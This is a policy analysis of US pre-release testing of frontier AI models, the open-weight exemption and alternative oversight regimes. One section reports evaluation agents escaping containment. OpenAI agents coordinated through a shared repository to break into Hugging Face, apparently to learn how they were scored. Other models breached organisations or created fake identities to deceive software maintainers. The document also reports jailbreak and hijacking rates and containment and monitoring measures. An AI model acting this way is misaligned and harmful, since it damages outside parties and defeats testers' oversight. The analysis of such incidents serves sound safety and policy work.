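Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving the government a role in choosing which partners get early access to models could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites Anthropic as a reason to take the warning seriously. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. A few months later, Trump's executive order gave the administration a say in who would get early access to Anthropic's models.

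This shows that officials may have to judge a company that the government is in dispute with, but not that politics has changed a test result. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to accept a limited launch of GPT-5.6, which is some evidence against favouritism. While test results are secret, the public cannot properly check whether politics has influenced them, and critics already worry that CAISI's reporting line could lead it to soften its findings.

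Companies had little chance to study the rules. Security does not explain this, although it is a good reason to keep test questions and unpatched flaws secret. Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026) reports that people at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the framework, so companies essentially had to rely on memory. A company without the text would struggle to show that officials had treated a rival more leniently.

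The same secrecy can hide harm that results from testing. According to Axios, the final framework had no process for companies to publicly report harm that a model causes before its release. By September, unreleased models had caused harm in several incidents.

### When the test causes the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model had trouble completing their tasks. Nolan summarises an account in which the agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, which gradually became a message board where they shared partial exploits and divided up work. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying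 to find out how the evaluation was scored.

Other testers had different kinds of failure.

| Tester | How models reached real systems | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents got out of a supposedly isolated test | They broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | The company had set up some tests incorrectly | Its models breached three organisations |
| Irregular, testing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | A setup error gave the model internet access | It broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes |
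| UK AISI | The institute deliberately allowed internet access | Models created fake identities and tried to deceive real software maintainers |

UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute said these came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, so the number of affected runs is a better guide to how often models acted without authorisation. The institute had switched off important cyber safeguards for these capability tests, which made any failure to contain the models more dangerous.

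These cases do not favour testing before release over testing after it. OpenAI's incident involved an unreleased model, so waiting for public testing would not have prevented it. A government review shortly before launch would also have come too late, because the agents had started coordinating about two months before the attack. UK AISI ran its tests in July, when some customers already had both models. An official tester can cause the kind of harm it is trying to prevent, whether it tests before or after release.

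Containment, the set of measures that keep a test from affecting anyone outside it, matters most. A tester can block internet access by default, keep real passwords out of the environment and watch for unexpected connections during a run. Somebody must also be able to stop the run quickly, because reading the transcripts the next day may explain an attack but is too late to protect the victim. UK AISI responded to its incidents by building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

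Containment makes some tests less realistic, as the simulated internet did in UK AISI's later test of Astra. Containment is usually still worth it when the safeguards are off. A tester who needs real internet access should probably restrict it to a few approved sites.

The high-security storage and access logs in the US framework could help, but protecting the weights from theft is different from preventing a running model from accessing other people's computers.

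### Does the exemption reward publishing weights?

In principle, a developer could avoid a US review by publishing its model's weights. But the review is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days, so a leading company would usually lose more than it gained by doing this. Competitors would get a copy of its best model, and it would lose much of its income from selling access.

The incentive is stronger for a company that already plans to publish its model's weights. It might release them immediately rather than first offer a closed service that officials could treat as a covered model. Outsiders would then lose the period in which they can test the model while its developer can still change every copy. A company with a model close to the secret threshold might also prefer publication if it feared a long dispute with officials, since the framework reportedly states that it does not restrict open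 models after release.

Tech Brew suggests the exemption may mean the administration wants more American open-weight models. If so, officials might see additional open-weight releases as a benefit rather than a loophole. The exemption probably changes little for Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on voluntary cooperation.

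The August reports on the exemption do not name any company that published weights to avoid review. They appeared within days of the White House meeting, so they could hardly have recorded such a decision. The motive would also be hard to prove, because a company could say it published the weights to attract developers or compete with Chinese models. Stronger evidence would be a company switching from a planned closed release to open weights after learning that its model was likely to qualify for review.

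Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told industry representatives on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. The possible change makes it risky for companies to build a long-term strategy around the exemption, but it could encourage a company with a nearly finished model to release it before any change takes effect.

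## Should open-weight models be reviewed before release too?

The main reason to review open-weight models before release is that nobody can withdraw them afterwards. The main reasons against it are that developers abroad can ignore a US review and that it could slow down the American companies competing with them. The two sides disagree less than the public argument suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory testing but opposes a ban on open weights, and the industry letter defending open weights does not mention review before release. Proposals between the two positions differ over who would do the testing and what would happen if a model did badly.

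### The case for reviewing every capable model

Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website in July 2026 that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing." He wants tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He thinks open-weight models may carry more risk because nobody can easily monitor or withdraw them. But he wants testing, not a rule set in advance, to determine whether a particular model is too dangerous.

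Amodei doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers, and his best example is biology. A maintainer can often patch a software flaw within weeks. But if an open-weight model helped someone turn a virus into a weapon, developing and distributing a vaccine could take years, however quickly researchers noticed the problem. The US review would not address this danger even without the exemption, because the June order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities.

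Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar system on July 14. Developers would share each frontier model with a new standards body up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The plan covers open and closed models from any country, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*.

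Both men lead companies that sell access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that such companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight ones. David Sacks has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules that keep smaller rivals out. Amodei says protecting Anthropic from competition has never been his goal. He also rejects a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models, although such a ban would probably bring Anthropic more customers. Google's interest is more mixed because it also publishes some open-weight models.

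Whether mandatory testing would favour closed models depends on what counts as a pass. Suppose an open-weight model and a closed model have the same dangerous abilities, and both refuse 99% of dangerous requests. If refusals are enough, both pass, even though anyone can remove the open-weight model's refusals. If safeguards must survive tampering, the open-weight model fails. The stricter rule reflects the risk better, but as models improve, it could stop developers from publishing the weights of any frontier model, which is close to the ban that Amodei says he does not want.

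Senator Maggie Hassan's plans raise the same problem. Hassan, the next chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, told NHPR after the GAO tests that a company should not release a new model "until it is clear that they have safeguards in place" against such misuse (*Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities*, 2026). She did not mention open weights. Taken literally, her rule would be almost impossible for developers of dangerous open-weight models to meet. A bill would have to exempt these models, ban them, or judge them by what they can do without safeguards.

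Hassan has no product to sell. She says she wants a level playing field so that companies do not compete by cutting safety work. Other committees also oversee parts of AI policy, and she expects the Democrats to combine their work in one package. To become law, it would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

### Can a US review reach developers abroad?

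A US agency cannot make Moonshot hand over an unreleased model or stop it from publishing the weights. A mandatory review could therefore delay American open-weight models while Chinese ones appeared on schedule. It would also miss much of what people use. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads of open-weight models on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models made up 36.5%, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

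Hassabis would use access to the US market as leverage. If US companies could deploy only models that had passed the test, a Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have a reason to submit its model. This could protect those customers from models that a malicious web page can easily hijack. But any test enforced only through the US market would do little about criminals, who could download the weights anyway. Amodei makes this point against bans on Chinese models, observing that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

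Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it would also be in China's interest. An agreement on hacking looks harder, since governments use hacking against each other.

A rule that bound only American developers would matter most if an American company planned to publish a model well beyond anything available from China, because a delay would keep attackers from getting a new ability. It would achieve little if an equally capable Chinese model were already public.

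### The case for leaving open models out

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the Las Vegas conference in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and "be obsolete 48 hours after" the process that produced it, according to The Straits Times. He speaks for an administration that wants American AI companies to stay ahead. The speed of change is a good reason to avoid fixed rules, as UK AISI's hardest network test illustrates. But it applies equally to closed models, so it is not a reason for a voluntary review to include closed models and leave out open ones.

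Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a more specific case: "Open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty" (quoted in Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*). Huang wants both open-weight and closed frontier models. Shepard (2026) notes that wider adoption of open-weight models could increase chip sales for companies such as Nvidia, since everyone who runs a copy needs hardware.

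Huang made these remarks in support of an open letter of July 24, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces. The letter began with about 25 signatories; CBS News later counted more than 70, and by August 3 there were more than 270. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They also say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

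Many signatories would gain from wider use of open-weight models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run them. Startups can build products on them without paying a frontier developer for every request. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir, a defence contractor, have promoted open models as a way for customers to control costs. OpenAI also signed, although Axios had reported two days earlier that the company was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI publishes some open-weight models but earns most of its money from closed ones.

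The letter supports the exemption less strongly than it first appears to. Its signatories oppose prohibiting open weights and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", but they also call for investment in shared evaluation tools and favour "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". A company could sign it and still accept a review that only informed developers and officials, though it would probably object to one that could block publication. Elon Musk backed Huang's position. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that he also praised Hassabis's plan to test open and closed models, as did the chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI.

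On July 22, more than 200 startups sent a separate letter opposing an outright ban on foreign open-weight models. They warned that restrictions could weaken American startups and leave a few large companies with a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Their argument is also much stronger against a ban than against a short test.

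The Cato Institute considers restrictions on open models a greater danger now than the models themselves. It argues that open and closed models suit different needs and that the government should not favour either. One of its examples is Hugging Face's use of open models after a break-in at the company, though the article wrongly blames Claude for the attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out. Cato's call for neutrality also counts against the exemption, because the government favours open models if it asks only developers of closed ones to wait 30 days.

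A programmer who blogs as antirez argues that open weights are the mildest of the serious AI risks. He expects the first serious incident to begin inside a frontier developer, during a test or through a mistake by someone with early access. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, though a review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent it. His argument supports monitoring how developers use their models internally, but it is a poor reason to exempt open models from a review that closed models must undergo.

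### What public scrutiny can still change

In response to the loss of control, the open letter argues that many independent teams can find weaknesses and build protections. CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek, which the Manhattan Institute summarises, show how this can help. When testers used common jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models CAISI chose for comparison complied with 8%. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on GPT-5 or Opus 4.

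OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness alone did not cause DeepSeek's weakness. These results could have helped a bank choose the safer model or an attacker find one that would follow malicious instructions.

Some harm remains even after a customer switches models. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the US government. A company that had used one of them for months would have to check the code the model had written, because installing a better model would not repair that code. An earlier test could have prevented some of that work, but only if the testers had thought to vary what they told the model about the user.

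Supporters of the exemption can reply that the US review would add little, because it is voluntary and cannot block a release. If testers can start on the day a developer publishes the weights, a review gives them their findings at most 30 days earlier. However, the developer can act on a finding only during those 30 days. The value of a voluntary review therefore depends on whether developers would change or delay a model because of it. OpenAI tested dangerous altered versions of gpt-oss before publishing it, which suggests that some developers would at least want to know what a review found.

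### Legal protection in return for open releases

US antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors because companies that work together can fix prices or keep others out. Leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from this liability so that they can cooperate against threats such as distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that generally favours markets, would grant it but require any company that claimed it to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each one passed an independent risk evaluation.

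The schedule is meant to solve a commercial problem. American developers publish open-weight models irregularly, so businesses cannot plan around them. Chinese developers release theirs more often and under more generous licences. If American companies did the same, more businesses might choose models that an independent evaluator had examined before publication.

For this to work, a model has to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away its developer's secrets. The Manhattan Institute believes such models exist but admits the range is narrow. The range could also disappear, because each improvement in Chinese models raises the ability an American model needs to compete, while the safety limit may stay where it is. Once the best Chinese model passed that limit, no American model could be both competitive and safe enough to publish. The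 evaluators could raise the limit on the grounds that attackers already had a comparable model, but they would then be accepting more danger with each release.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent might support only half of this deal. In September he called for more American open-source models and warned against regulatory capture by large developers. He also told a House committee not to give AI companies "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Antitrust protection is narrower than immunity from lawsuits over the harm a model causes, but Bessent was partly responding to Amodei's request for a limited waiver to let companies discuss safety with each other.

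Bessent thinks developers will take the most care if they have to pay for harm. That could work fairly well for a closed model, whose developer controls it throughout. If someone removes the refusals from an open-weight model and uses it in an attack, a court would have to decide how much the original developer is to blame. The attacker may be impossible to find, or have no money to pay.

### An industry-funded regulator

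Bessent's proposed regulator would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) and report to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would help set the standards, as would Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted attacks on banks. Eastland and Cook could not establish how the government would fund the regulator or what tests it would use, and their report does not mention open-weight models.

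FINRA has power because brokers generally need to be members to deal with the public, so expulsion can end a broker's business. A developer that gives its weights away may have few paying customers to lose, and a foreign developer may have none in the United States. For open-weight models, the regulator would probably have to act against the American companies that host or use them.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three experts, including a former chief AI officer of the NSA, compare an industry-funded tester with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be an exceptionally valuable target for spies. They propose that the industry should not fund the people who define "safe" and "tested",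 but could instead pay for testing tools that every evaluator can use.

That separation matters especially for open weights. If closed-model companies paid for the standards, they could define a safe model as one whose developer can monitor every user, and no open-weight model would qualify. Hassabis would include open-source representatives on the board, which could help, but the other members could still outvote them.

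Amodei would give a federal agency the power to block releases from the start, like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers an international forum led by the US that certifies countries and companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the forum would enforce its standards by controlling access to frontier models and markets. This would become less effective as open-weight models improved, since a country shut out of the best closed models could download something nearly as good. Axios adds that startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have the necessary lawyers and security staff.

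### Outside assessors and neutral thresholds

The Federation of American Scientists would keep the June order but change who carries it out. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models, and government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a power company, for example, could see whether it qualified. The federation accepts that another assessor adds time and cost. These centres could examine an open-weight model as easily as a closed one, and they would not need the developer's permission once the weights were published.

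The simplest neutral way to decide which models to assess is to count the computing operations used in training. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require testing by the Department of Energy before deployment for any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over weights, code and training data on request or face daily fines.

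A common estimate of training operations is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. A model that used 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the bill's threshold. Distillation can reduce the number of operations further. A capable open-weight model could therefore fall outside a rule that treated open and closed models alike, because its developer trained it efficiently.

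Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but only for developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These financial limits would exempt small companies, even those with a dangerous model. The framework suggests moving to capability thresholds over time and offers several ways to deter unsafe releases, including fines and court orders. In extreme cases an agency could restrict a model already in use, though that would not help with downloaded copies.

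A threshold based on ability targets the danger directly, but someone has to test a model to know whether it exceeds the threshold. One solution is to use the number of training operations, or the developer's own results, to choose models for a short screening test. Testers would then give a full review only to those that did well on dangerous tasks. Officials could apply the June order's threshold to open-weight models in this way without rewriting the order.

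### Staged release and first-day tests

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 suggests how other developers could stage their releases. A developer would first offer the model as a closed service and give evaluators the weights, then publish the weights after an agreed interval. Moonshot published them 11 days after launching the service. An interval of 30 or 60 days would give outsiders more time to attack the service while the developer could still change every copy.

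Evaluators would need the weights because testing only the hosted service could not show how easily someone could remove the model's refusals. They would also need to check that the published file was the one they had tested, which they could do with a cryptographic signature. The cost to the developer is modest if it already planned to sell the service. But a small developer may be unable to afford two months of hosting a large model, and a competitor that published immediately would attract users first.

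If a developer refuses to wait, a government could prepare to test the model on the day its weights are released. Downloading Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes, for example, would take about 37 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The hardest tests take much longer. A typical run by GPT-6 Astra on UK AISI's Zero Energy network lasted almost two days, so even a well-prepared team would probably need about three days for a first result.

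To meet that schedule, the team would have to reserve computers, agree on a standard set of tests and have a safe way to remove a model's refusals. It could publish a short warning first and a full report later. Such testing is the most practical way to examine Chinese models because it needs no cooperation from abroad. It cannot keep a dangerous model from anyone, but the team could tell hospitals and software maintainers within days what attackers can now do. CAISI took three weeks or more with GLM-5.2.

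### Controls on hosting companies

Controls on the companies that host open-weight models would reach many users. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese developers' models accounted for more than 45% of the tokens used weekly on OpenRouter by April 2026. A government could require hosting companies to screen requests, check the identity of customers who want sensitive cyber features, and keep new models offline until a first test is complete. A host can also switch off every copy it runs, which the developer cannot do.

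In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The chips and servers needed to run very large models are plausible chokepoints. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress proposed a mandatory "kill switch" for AI models, according to CNA. For an open-weight model, only a hosting company could operate one.

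These controls would stop some unskilled attackers and protect ordinary customers. If a capable attacker loaded a private copy onto rented servers, the server company might not know which model was running. The company could look for customers renting enough chips to run a frontier model and ask how they were using them, but this would also burden universities and legitimate businesses. Attackers could move to hosts in another country, so the controls would work much better if several governments adopted them.

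### What the law requires in other places

None of the main regimes clearly requires a government test before a developer publishes weights. The European Union comes closest to treating open and closed frontier models alike.

| Jurisdiction | When testing happens | Who does it | Are open weights covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | During development and after release | The developer; the Commission can also evaluate models on the market | Yes, if the model poses systemic risk |
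| China | Before a service opens to the public | The provider, with review by regulators | The public service is covered; publishing weights alone may not be |
| United Kingdom | Before or after release, by agreement | UK AISI | UK AISI can test them, but no general law requires developers to submit them |
| California | The developer reports its assessment by the time of release | The developer, with any outside evaluators it chooses | Yes, above the size threshold |
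| New York, from January 1, 2027 | The developer assesses risks under its own published framework | The developer | Yes, above the size threshold |

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators. A model qualifies only if its licence lets people freely use, modify and distribute it, and its developer publishes the weights and information about its design. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

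Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Recalling an open-weight model would affect little more than the official download page.

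EU rules are also weak against people who alter a model. Under guidance the Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who uploads an uncensored version would usually not have to evaluate it under these rules. Other laws would still apply to an attacker.

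China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with regulators for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers the main chatbots. The measures do not apply to companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. Many Chinese developers of open-weight models also run a chatbot there, so regulators may see a version of the model anyway.

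"Security" has a different emphasis in these measures than in the American review. Providers following the 2024 technical guidance draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Much of the test concerns prohibited political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into computers.

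Britain relies on voluntary agreements between UK AISI and developers, so it cannot require access to an unreleased model or forbid its release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, UK AISI can test the model without an agreement, but it is too late to delay the release.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, which fits publishing weights. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties and require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois also regulates developers and does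 not test models itself.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest bills, similar to what companies already do, had become law. The federal government wants a national law that would replace the state rules. Anthropic argues that Congress should replace them only if the national law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. For now, California requires a large American developer that publishes a frontier model's weights to report on the model's risks, even though the White House reportedly does not ask to examine the model.
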